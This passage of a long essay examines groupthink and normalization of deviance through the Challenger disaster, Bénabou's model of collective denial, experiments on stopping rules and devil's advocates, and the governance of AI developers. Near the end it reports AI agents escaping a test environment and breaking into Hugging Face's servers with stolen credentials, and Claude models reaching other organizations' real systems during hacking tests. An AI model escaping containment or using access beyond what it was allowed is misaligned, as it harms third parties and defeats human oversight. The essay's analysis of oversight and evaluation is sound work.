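One of the supposed violations rested on a misunderstanding of NASA's terms. After extensive O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before each remaining flight that year. The commission's members thought he had ignored a ban on flying. But at NASA, a launch constraint required extra review, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and justified an exception.

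The commission's summary volume also misreported a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a NASA technician. According to the summary, Ray had called the booster design unacceptable. He had actually written that "no change" was unacceptable, and he listed changes that would make the design acceptable. Researchers who code statements from the report for groupthink studies may count errors like this one as evidence.

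Vaughan calls the pattern she found the normalization of deviance. After a flight, engineers would find O-ring damage that the design had not predicted and treat it as a possible sign of danger. They would analyze it, conclude that a second ring would hold if the first one failed, and classify the damage as an acceptable risk. The next flight came back safely, so the decision became a precedent. Each step looked reasonable, but together they widened the range of damage that NASA would accept.

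Engineers did not recognize the warnings at the time. They would fix a problem and several flights without damage would follow, which suggested that all was well. The worst damage up to then came in January 1985, after three nights of about 20°F on the launch pad, but they thought such a cold spell was unlikely to recur and did not rush to collect data on temperature. When erosion began to appear on every flight that summer, they took its regularity as a sign that they understood the joint.

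People higher up saw even less of the evidence. NASA's review before each flight began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but by the top level it was down to two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety inspectors visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had classified it as serious.

Vaughan does find external pressure, but it acted more slowly than the crises Janis described. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, which required frequent flights. Managers and engineers worked evenings and weekends to keep up, and nobody had to tell them that the schedule mattered. Over years, the threat of losing funds shaped what they considered normal, before it affected any particular meeting.

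### Which facts separate the two accounts

| Question | If the group was at fault | If the organization was at fault | What Vaughan's sources contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did judgment slip? | Mainly in the final discussions | Over years of earlier flights | The engineers who objected that night had recommended earlier launches despite the damage |
| Who decided? | A small, close-knit circle | People in many offices who need not know one another | 34 people at three sites, from NASA and a contractor |
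| What happened to procedures? | The group lacked or neglected them | People followed them | Managers observed every launch-decision rule |
| What happened to doubts? | Members hid them or talked themselves out of them | Members voiced them, and the rules gave them little weight | Engineers argued against launching, then fell silent |

The last row is the most evenly balanced, because Janis would predict the silence after Thiokol's private conference. The engineers still opposed the launch, so their silence was what McCauley calls compliance, not a change of mind. But rank and distance can explain it as well as friendship can. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure or anything." The people at each site also did not know what the others thought. During the private conference, the top decision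 maker at Marshall expected a cancellation and was listing the people he would have to call, while the engineers in Utah did not know that they had support elsewhere. Like the outside directors whom Westphal and Bednar surveyed, the doubters underestimated how many others shared their concerns.

The engineers also argued their case badly, which the groupthink account leaves out. They set themselves an 8:15 p.m. deadline so that NASA could decide before fueling began, and they divided up the charts without reviewing them together. They recommended a minimum launch temperature of 53°F, but their charts included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F and a record of trouble on the warmest flight, at 75°F. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers.

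NASA's rules required rigorous numbers for any recommendation, including a recommendation to stop. Vaughan argues that concern and hunches should have been enough to stop, and that is the most useful lesson here for anyone writing a safety rule. When evidence is scarce, a rule that requires proof of danger favors going ahead and one that requires proof of safety favors waiting, regardless of how well the people in the meeting get on.

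The two accounts also contradict each other on points that a closer reading could settle. Esser's 1995 study included a lack of methodical procedures among the antecedents of groupthink, while Vaughan found procedures everywhere. They may mean different things, since a group can obey every launch rule and still have no good method for weighing an unfamiliar danger. Vaughan also found similarity among members, which Esser did not, and thought it important. A NASA manager told her that "we are all engineers by training, so by training we think alike," and she traced the shared tolerance for risk partly to that training. Her evidence supports member similarity, one of Janis's antecedents, better than the groupthink study does.

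Later events support Vaughan's account. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of foam insulation struck its wing during launch. According to Vaughan, NASA had gradually grown used to foam debris, as it had to damaged O-rings. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager held up a large piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." If the fault in 1986 had lain only in one group, replacing its members should have removed it. The findings of the board that investigated the *Columbia* accident echoed Vaughan's, but they are not fully independent confirmation. Columbia Magazine reports that the board recruited her.

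Her account also has a base-rate problem. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same failure category as the boosters, and she found the phrase "acceptable risk" in the paperwork for other components throughout the program. If engineers normalized flaws in many parts and only a few caused disasters, we can't use normalization alone to tell a dangerous habit from the ordinary work of flying an experimental machine. She also relied partly on interviews with people who had reason to say they had followed the rules, though the documents she used from before the accident are less open to that suspicion.

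Vaughan's account explains more of the record than groupthink does. Groupthink may help explain the silence at the end of the call, but not why NASA considered damaged seals normal or why the engineers had so little data on the effects of cold.

The Challenger case complicates the argument for advance commitments, because NASA already had rules linking evidence to reviews, and staff obeyed them while the accepted level of damage rose. An AI developer could repeat the pattern if it relaxed a danger threshold each time a model crossed it without incident. But it is also hard to set a limit in the middle of an argument. Marshall's managers resisted the 53°F limit partly because it would have applied to every later flight and disrupted the schedule. If engineers had proposed it a year earlier, with no shuttle on the launch pad, they would at least have had time to test it.

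### The Iraq estimate

A similar dispute arose after US intelligence agencies wrongly concluded, in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, that Iraq was accumulating weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee blamed groupthink, finding that analysts had shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programs and had interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit. The political scientist Robert Jervis objected that Janis's theory concerns small groups whose members meet and value their solidarity, whereas the estimate was the work of a large bureaucracy spread over many agencies. His book on intelligence failures, reviewed in the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, examines explanations for the mistake. The analysts may still well have reinforced one another's assumptions. But if thousands of people can share a mistaken belief without belonging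 to one close-knit group, some other process must be able to spread it.

### Denial without group pressure

In *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou models how denial can spread through a group without pressure to conform. Members don't learn from one another's behavior either, since they all receive the same news. Each decides privately, and perhaps unconsciously, whether to face bad news or explain it away. Denial can spread because one person's denial changes how painful the truth is for the others.

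Each member of a joint project chooses whether to press on (e = 1) or stop (e = 0), and eventually receives

U = θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

Here ē is the average choice of the other members, and θ is the value of the project, which is θ_H after good news and the lower θ_L after bad news. The weight α measures how much a member's result depends on his or her own choice, so 1 − α measures how far members share a common fate. Pressing on costs c. While they wait for the result, members also feel hope or dread, equal to s times the payoff they expect. A member's total well-being is therefore

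−ce + s × (expected U) + (actual U)

The full model also discounts later payoffs and includes a cost of suppressing news, which can be very small.

Now suppose the news is bad. Let λ be the fraction of the other members who face it, and let r be how sure a member who denies it becomes that the news was good. Members who face the news stop, and those who deny it press on. The gain from denying the news, compared with facing it, is

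D = (1 + s)αθ_L − c + s r[θ_H − θ_L + (1 − α)λθ_L]

Colleagues' behavior affects D only through the last term, where λ multiplies θ_L. If θ_L is negative, D rises as λ falls, so denial becomes more attractive as more colleagues deny. Denial is therefore contagious only if pressing on after bad news harms the other members. If θ_L is positive, colleagues who press on make the bad news less bad and so easier to face. Bénabou calls the harmful case groupthink and the helpful one group morale, and gives team sports as an example of group morale.

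The ferry company's five directors illustrate this. Suppose the May sailing is worth 10 if the gearbox is sound and −10 if it is faulty. Before the engineer's letter, the directors put the chance of a sound gearbox at 90%. Each director's own choice accounts for a fifth of the result (α = 0.2), pressing on itself takes 1 from a director's well-being, and s is 0.25. In the letter, the engineer reports that the gearbox is faulty. The table shows one director's well-being in each situation.

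| | The other four face the letter | The other four deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She faces it | 0 | −8 result, −2 dread = **−10** |
| She denies it | −1 cost, −2 result, +2.5 hope = **−0.5** | −1 cost, −10 result, +2 hope = **−9** |

She does best to do what the others do, whether they face the letter or deny it. Her hope is smaller in the second column (8 instead of 10) because she knows that the board habitually explains bad news away, so she is only 90% sure of her cheerful belief. The same five people, with the same personalities and the same letter, could settle into either habit.

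Bénabou shows that both habits can sustain themselves over some range of s if

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where q is the initial chance of good news. The directors satisfy this easily, since the left side is 2 and the right side is 8. With these numbers, both outcomes are possible when s is between about 0.19 and 0.30. Directors who care less about hope and dread always face the letter, and directors who care more always deny it.

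A sole owner with the same feelings (α = 1) would accept what the letter said. Denial would give her 2.5 of hope, but continuing would cost 1 and she would bear the whole loss of 10, for a total of −8.5, compared with 0 for stopping. As a board member, she bears only a fifth of the harm from her own mistake and cannot avoid the harm from the other members' mistakes.

### When everyone's fortune rides on one project

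In the model, collective denial is most likely where members cannot easily leave and have much to lose together, for instance when their skills, pensions or reputations are tied to one firm. It is also more likely in ventures that use new, complex technology and usually pay off but carry a small chance of disaster. Heavy borrowing and performance bonuses that depend on the same market increase the danger. When members' fates are very closely tied, worse news can push a realistic group into denial, because it makes the others' mistakes more frightening.

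Bénabou offers some evidence that people behave this way. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock, and most never sold it, though they could have at almost any point before the collapse. Before the 2008 financial crisis, managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts of other industries were. In experiments, people also underreact to bad news about their own intelligence. This evidence fits wishful thinking, but it doesn't show one person's denial spreading to another. Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm.

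In the model, denial spreads down a hierarchy. A manager's delusions can lead to staff losing their jobs, but a worker's delusions barely affect the manager, so staff tend to adopt the manager's attitude to bad news and have little influence on it. Directive leaders have no special role in the model. A chief executive who never interrupts anyone could still spread denial by continuing to invest as if the warnings did not matter.

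*Challenger* only partly fits Bénabou's model. He cites the inquiry into the accident as a striking record of groupthink, and NASA and Thiokol did depend on a single program. But the group members in his model receive bad news that they could recognize, while the engineers in Vaughan's account received results that looked reassuring. The engineers may have failed to gather temperature data because they did not want to know, or because they did not expect another cold spell. Distinguishing these explanations would require evidence on whether people who stood to lose more from bad news looked for it less.

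The argument for advance commitment is clearer in the model than anywhere in Janis. On the ferry board, denial lowers each director's payoff by 9 after bad news. It also lowers the payoff by 0.5 after good news, because nobody can fully trust the good news. The expected loss is 1.35 per director. Before any letter arrives, each director would give up as much as 1.35 to belong to a board that is certain to acknowledge any bad news.

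The directors would feel differently once they had spent their money and effort. A colleague who brought up the gearbox then could only replace their expected gain of 8 with an expected loss of 10, lowering each director's well-being by 4.5, so they would have every reason not to listen. Bénabou concludes that organizations should protect dissent in advance, through whistleblower rules, devil's advocates and guarantees of free speech, even though the members may all want to silence the dissenter later. Such protections also make denial less attractive from the start, because members expect the truth to come out.

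The argument assumes that the members suffer when the project goes wrong. If most of the harm from an AI model fell on people outside the company, θ_L could be positive for everyone inside it. Denial would then no longer be contagious, but the members might still be better off ignoring a warning, and they would have no reason of their own to commit to hearing it. An outside body, such as a regulator or a court, would have to impose the commitment.

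## Experiments on remedies: accountability, assigned critics and stopping rules

Bénabou's case for protecting dissent in advance comes from a mathematical model, and Janis drew his remedies from the same historical cases as his theory. Experiments are better evidence of whether such measures improve decisions, but researchers have tested only some of them.

Aldag and Fuller list several measures that Janis recommended besides an impartial leader, outside experts, a devil's advocate and a second-chance meeting. Janis said leaders should invite doubts, and members should discuss the matter with trusted associates and report back what they heard. He also said the group should sometimes split into subgroups and, if a competitor is involved, study the competitor's warning signals and possible intentions.

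Experiments on directive leaders support Janis's advice to leaders, and other researchers have tested the devil's advocate. But none of the laboratory studies in Esser's 1998 review tested the use of trusted associates, outside experts, subgroups or second-chance meetings. Researchers have studied accountability and stopping rules more, though neither is on Janis's list of remedies.

### Answering for the decision

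People are accountable for a decision when they expect to have to justify it to someone. In 1991 Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld held the members of some groups individually accountable for the group's decision, held other groups collectively accountable, and did not tell the rest that they would be accountable. According to Esser, the accountable groups found it harder to agree. Their members tried more often to influence the decision and shared influence more equally. They also made better and less risky decisions. Individual accountability had the stronger effect.

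The researchers took at least 14 measurements, covering symptoms of groupthink, ten aspects of the discussion, and the riskiness and quality of the decision. Accountability changed five of them. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the finding is probably not a fluke.

A follow-up experiment in 1992 gave weaker support. Kroon, van Kreveld and Rabbie compared groups of men with groups of women, and accountability made both less sure of what their group could achieve. Accountable men were also more convinced that they could do better with more information, and they shared influence more equally. Among the women, the groups with no accountability shared influence most equally. The researchers measured decision quality again, but Esser lists no improvement this time. So there is better evidence that accountability lowers a group's confidence than that it improves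 its decisions.

These results seem to conflict with the videotape experiments, in which cohesive groups decided worse when a bad performance might end up in a training class, even though they too were answerable for their work. One possible explanation is that the videotaping threatened the reputation of the group as a whole, whereas individual accountability gives each member a reason to hold a view they can defend alone. The first videotape experiment fits this explanation, since the threatened groups without a shared label made the best decisions. If the explanation is correct, board members may be more likely to unite defensively when the board answers for its decisions as a body than when each member has to explain their own vote.

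### Unanimity and the DeLorean jury

In two experiments reported in *Psychological Entrapment in Group Decision-Making*, Kameda and Sugimori (1993) told some three-person groups to make an initial decision by majority vote and others to make it unanimously. The unanimous groups more often became trapped in the course they had chosen, even though a unanimity rule lets a single doubter hold up a bad plan. The results suggested that this was due to how alike the members' opinions were at the start and to a group norm of rationalizing.

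The ferry company shows how a unanimity rule might encourage rationalization. Suppose three directors vote, and two want to sail in May. Under majority rule, they can outvote the third, who goes on doubting. If the vote must be unanimous, they have to persuade her, and by the time they succeed, all three have rehearsed the reasons not to worry about the gearbox, so they have answers ready when the engineer's letter arrives.

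Kameda and Sugimori studied what happened after a group had chosen, not how many bad choices a lone doubter might have prevented. Their groups also had to agree on some course, so the unanimity rule did not quite give each member a veto. A company could instead require every director's approval before a ship sails, so that a single director could keep it in port. An experiment on that rule might produce different results.

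The federal jury that acquitted John DeLorean in 1984, which had to reach a unanimous verdict, is the best-known example of a group that seems to have escaped groupthink. According to Esser's summary, Neck and Moorhead found five antecedents of groupthink in the jury: cohesion, insulation, similarity among members, stress and low self-esteem. The other two antecedents were absent, since the jury had no directive leader and followed methodical procedures. Neck and Moorhead gave most of the credit to the procedures.

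A single case cannot show how much the procedures helped and how much the impartial leader did, and the laboratory evidence for leaders is stronger. In a 1985 experiment, Callaway, Marriott and Esser gave some groups guidance on how to decide. These groups took longer but did not make better decisions. Groups made up of dominant people did make better decisions, and their members reported less anxiety and expressed more agreement and more disagreement. Esser presumes that such people find disagreement less stressful. If so, choosing directors who don't mind an argument could help as much as giving them a procedure, though a board of dominant people may have other problems.

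The jurors also worked under a standard of proof that the court had fixed before the trial and that they could not change, an advantage no company board has. They had nothing invested in either verdict, whereas the people who decide whether to stop a project have usually spent months or years on it.

### Pretended and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a devil's advocate could replace someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how Nemeth tested this. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but were written by the researchers. Two of them agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some conditions the third person, B, argued for a high sum. Participants learned either that this was B's true opinion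 or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

B's arguments were identical in both versions, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about B's sincerity. When participants listed their thoughts about the case afterward, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed thoughts that supported the view they already held.

That experiment left B's real opinion unknown when B was playing a role. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates, one known to agree with the position they argued, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. They also measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates. This is most surprising for the advocate who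 believed the position, since that person differed from a sincere dissenter only in having been assigned to argue it.

Nemeth explains, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that sincere disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, but they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. Nemeth adds that a majority draws its power from being unanimous, so a single challenger frees others to disagree even if the challenger is wrong. If Thomson was right that the group treated George Ball as its official devil's advocate, it had turned a sincere dissenter into an assigned one, which may be why President Johnson could tolerate Ball's objections to the Vietnam War.

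An assigned critic may still be better than none. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, 25 groups worked on a complex planning task, some with a devil's advocate and others using dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan. Every group used one method or the other, so the experiment cannot show how much either adds to an ordinary discussion.

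A company cannot order anyone to disagree sincerely, but it can avoid driving away the people who have real doubts and can give them a place on the agenda.

### Stopping rules for failing products

A stopping rule goes further than the other remedies by settling part of the decision before discussion begins. The best evidence comes from research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to stay with a failing course despite bad news. Most of these experiments tested people deciding alone, so they show how a rule affects a manager's judgment but not how a group under pressure would treat it.

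For their 1997 article *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin asked senior executives to decide whether to keep a new product on the market after its launch had failed. The executives showed a strong bias toward keeping it. The researchers then tested five decision aids, none of which removed the bias completely. Neither better information nor asking executives to write their own stopping rule at launch reduced the bias much. Bringing in a new person to make the later decision worked best, marginally ahead of having executives commit at launch to a rule that somebody else had already set.

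The 1997 study is the most direct experimental test of an advance commitment. The difference between the two kinds of rule matters because an executive who writes a personal rule may set it too loosely or ignore it. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that some decision makers in that study "simply ignored their own stated stopping rule".

Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) had earlier compared several ways of making people respond to evidence that a project was losing. One of the most effective was to set minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if missed. Another was to make a bad outcome less threatening to the decision maker, which resembles the excuse that improved threatened groups' decisions.

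A later experiment suggests that a stopping rule can make things worse. *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) adapted the 1997 study's case, in which a company sells a new emission valve to carmakers. The participants were MBA students, many of them working professionals. Half acted as the product manager who had decided to launch the valve, and the other half took over the decision two years later. Some learned that the valve needed a minimum share of the market. Liang set the actual share just below that minimum and asked participants whether to continue.

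| Minimum share | Actual share | Who decided | Continued without the rule | Continued with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.75% | The person who launched it | 67% | 77% |
| 25% | 23.75% | A new person | 35% | 69% |
| 10% | 9.5% | The person who launched it | 60% | 65% |
| 10% | 9.5% | A new person | 25% | 56% |

In all four comparisons, more people continued when they had a rule telling them to stop than when they had no rule. The differences among the original managers were small enough to be chance, but those among the new deciders were not. Liang argues that the minimum becomes a goal. People who compare the product's 23.75% with the 25% minimum see a near success, whereas those who know only that it has fallen far short of its forecast see a failure. People with a rule thought the product was doing less badly, rating it 4.17 on average on a nine-point scale of how badly it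 was doing, compared with 5.03 for those without one.

Liang's participants had not promised to follow the rule, whereas the executives in the 1997 study had committed themselves to it at launch. This might explain why a rule set by someone else worked in one study and backfired in the other. Alternatively, rules may work when a project misses the limit by a wide margin but fail when it misses narrowly. Liang did not test larger misses or establish how close to the limit a result must be for the effect to appear.

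A danger limit for an AI model could have the same weakness. If a model is slightly over the limit, the leadership team may focus on how little it would take to bring it back under and think less about why the company set the limit there. Requiring a fixed response to any breach, however small, could reduce this temptation.

A rule may also help by changing how people read the evidence. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented a project in a "real options" format, which treats an investment as a series of choices to revisit as events unfold. Participants who saw this format at the start judged later bad news to be more negative and more important, and they were less inclined to persist. In this setting, keeping the original decision maker was better than bringing in a new one. It may therefore help a leadership team to decide in advance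 which events would count as bad news, even if it does not yet decide how to respond.

### Giving the decision to someone else

People who start a project have a reason to defend it, which suggests that someone else should decide whether it continues. According to Liang, a 2012 meta-analysis of escalation research by Sleesman and colleagues concluded that the need to justify one's earlier choices is a powerful cause of escalation. It also found that undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals behaved alike, which makes the many student experiments somewhat easier to trust.

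Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the idea on 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. The employees imagined running a division of the firm that had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000, but the customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. They could stop and lose the $60,000 for certain, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of earning back the whole $100,000. The expected loss from continuing was 0.8 × $100,000, or $80,000.

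Half of the employees read that they had authorized the spending themselves, and half read that a predecessor had. The results gave only conditional support for having one person authorize spending and another decide whether to continue it. The researchers also told some employees that the original decision had been a good one, to make failure less personally threatening. This did not make them more willing to stop, which conflicts with Simonson and Staw's finding that making a bad outcome less threatening helps people stop.

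Bringing in a new decision maker may not stop a failing project, because the decision depends on what people believe about the project and not only on who started it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues asked participants whether to continue with a product and told them that continuing had a lower expected value than stopping, giving both figures. Of the 130 participants whose answers they analyzed, 68 (52%) continued anyway. People who had favored the product from the start underrated the bad news, even if someone else had decided to launch it. Once the researchers took these beliefs into account, personal involvement no longer had a statistically significant effect.

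Their conclusion that involvement was not the main cause of escalation may be too strong. After the adjustment, the odds of continuing were still about 2.2 times as high for people who had been more involved, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 6. The experiment gives good evidence that optimism matters but does not rule out a substantial effect of responsibility.

Biyalogorsky and his colleagues advised giving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project. Such a person is harder to find than someone who did not launch it. If the ferry directors hand the May decision to a fellow director who missed the February meeting but has heard for months how well the purchase is going, the new decision maker will share their optimism. Even an outsider may not be enough. The same article cites a 2002 study of commercial lending by McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, in which changing the decision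 maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it.

Liang's results show that two sensible remedies do not always work better together. Newcomers without a rule were the most willing of all to stop, but most newcomers with a rule continued when their result fell just below it. A company that brings in an independent reviewer but asks only whether the project has met its minimum may lose much of the benefit of a fresh view.

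### Matching the rule to the fault

An advance rule can set a criterion, name a decision maker, require a written record or give dissenters a right to be heard that the leader cannot withdraw. These address different faults, and the evidence for them varies.

| What the rule does | Fault it would correct | Experimental support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the criterion for stopping | People read bad news in the light of what they already believe | Executives who committed to a ready-made rule persisted less | Near misses look like success, and people can ignore the rule |
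| Names someone else to decide | People defend the project they started | New decision makers usually persist less | A newcomer may share the same optimism |
| Requires each member to record a view and reasons | Members stay silent and take one another's silence for agreement | Individually accountable groups argued more and decided better in one experiment | Indirect evidence, since nobody tested a written record |
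| Gives dissenters standing | Members press doubters to conform or keep their warnings from the group | Sincere dissenters improved other people's solutions | It needs someone who still has doubts |

The last two suit a leadership team whose members hide their doubts, but a team whose members have persuaded themselves needs a criterion and an outsider to judge whether the project has met it. Leaders can't be sure which kind of team they have, so it makes sense to combine these provisions, despite the risk that a criterion will dull the outsider's judgment.

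Setting a criterion is also the function that is easiest to get wrong. In the conference call before the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof fell on the engineers who wanted to wait. The ferry directors could make the same mistake by writing a rule that keeps the ship in port only if someone proves the gearbox is faulty, and such a rule would almost never prevent a sailing.

The table leaves out directive leadership, the fault with the most consistent laboratory evidence. A rule that the chief executive speaks last would require no resources and no predictions of future dangers, but others at the meeting may well know the chief executive's views before it starts.

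### Who can change the rule

The group that writes a rule can usually rewrite it, and the people the rule is about to stop are the ones who most want to. They may also simply ignore it. In Liang's second experiment, more than half of the participants who had read that the company should end the project if its market share fell below 10% continued at 9.5%. Nobody enforced the rule, and participants did not have to explain why they had broken it. Companies may not rely much on such rules either. A 2014 study of product development by Sarangee and colleagues, which Liang cites, found no team that reported using stopping rules to prevent escalation.

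Suppose the ferry directors resolve in January that no ship will sail while an engineer's warning is unanswered. In May, the same five votes can repeal the resolution and approve a sailing at a single meeting. The resolution binds the directors only to the extent that repealing it would embarrass them, and repeal would hardly embarrass them if the resolution was never published.

A board could instead apply an amended safety rule only to ships or AI models that are not yet under review. The directors could still correct a bad rule, but not to get the current project approved. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution imposes a similar delay on changes to the pay of members of Congress, which take effect only after the next House election. The experiments on stopping rules did not test this kind of delay.

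A stopping rule needs some way to be corrected, because stopping can be a mistake too. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one had different effects on how managers treated their next project. A rule that halts sound projects could therefore also influence later decisions, and it would give its opponents a good argument for repeal.

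The directors could also give someone outside the company a say in any change to the rule. If the ferry's insurer had to consent before the board relaxed it, the directors would have to persuade someone who would pay for a breakdown and would gain little from beating the rival to the route.

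## Leadership teams at AI developers: what the public record shows

The argument for binding AI developers in advance begins with the claim that their leadership teams are cohesive, insulated and under external threat. The evidence consists of securities filings, testimony, published policies, outside reviews and news reports, and most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is a division of a much larger company, so it files no prospectus of its own, and its leaders answer to executives outside the division. Nobody has run Flowers's school-crisis experiment with the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic, or scored their meetings with a Q-sort.

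### Founders, friends and a staff letter

Anthropic most resembles the ferry company. Its seven founders worked together at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021, and two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, lists Dario as chief executive and a director, and Daniela as president and chair of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with roughly 48 million shares.

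Janis would call this a cohesive team. The laboratory results are less alarming, because cohesion did harm mainly when a group also had a directive leader or faced a threat. In Bénabou's model, the concern would be the team's shared financial stake. The founders' pledge reduces this concern, though each founder would still have a fortune and a reputation tied to one company.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. In the company's most famous display of unity, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

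It is hard to know why employees signed the letter, so it is weaker evidence of cohesion than it looks. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a mass departure would have ended the sale. Once most people had signed, a missing name would also have stood out. Ilya Sutskever, a founder and director who had voted for the dismissal a few days earlier, also signed.

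The board did not behave like Janis's groups, since four of its six members removed the leader. But in an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He censored himself without being persuaded, which McCauley would call compliance. Witnesses to a failure have reason to remember early doubts, but Sutskever, like Schlesinger, had put his on paper before the outcome, in a 52-page memo he sent the independent directors before the vote.

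Most of OpenAI's founders and most of its 2023 directors have since left, so the episode is poor evidence of how close its leaders are now. At Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the laboratory in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, were still working together in 2025. Outsiders can see little there beyond a long partnership, which Janis never thought was enough to cause groupthink.

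### Dismissals and redactions

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

The most serious recent dispute concerns three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed by the start of October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, traces the background to July, when OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

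OpenAI said that an investigation found the three employees it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

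The researchers sent their letter to the bodies that are supposed to hear such complaints, namely the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak as openly as they had until the week before.

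Outsiders can't tell whose account of the firings is right, but both could be partly true. A company may dismiss people for a real breach of confidentiality, and the remaining staff may still decide to tell an evaluator less. So far, the only evidence that staff have done this is that three former employees fear it. An internal survey wouldn't settle the question, since people in Flowers's experiment felt free to speak even when they shared fewer facts.

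Anthropic, by contrast, has given outside evaluators more access, but with limits on what they can publish. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, carried a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered.

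Those redactions keep evidence from the public, but Janis was worried about what leaders learn. METR's staff saw the evidence and could tell Anthropic's leaders what they thought of it, so the leaders are less insulated than the heavy redactions suggest. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment of how strong the hidden evidence is.

Preparing files for an outside organization has already led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organizations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling files for METR in August noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and a scan of these turned up a fourth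 incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The request for files led to the discovery of the fourth incident without a critic having to persuade anyone.

METR may not be independent enough of Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to the company and without any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection matters because McCauley found that similarity of members' background and outlook was one of the better predictors of groupthink in Janis's cases. An evaluator who shares the company's assumptions can find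 a missing transcript and still overlook whatever both of them take for granted. But an evaluator with no such ties might lack the skill to interpret the transcripts.

### The last word and the first word

OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on safeguards, but the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Leaders who overrule a safety objection therefore have to do it openly enough for the committee's directors to ask why.

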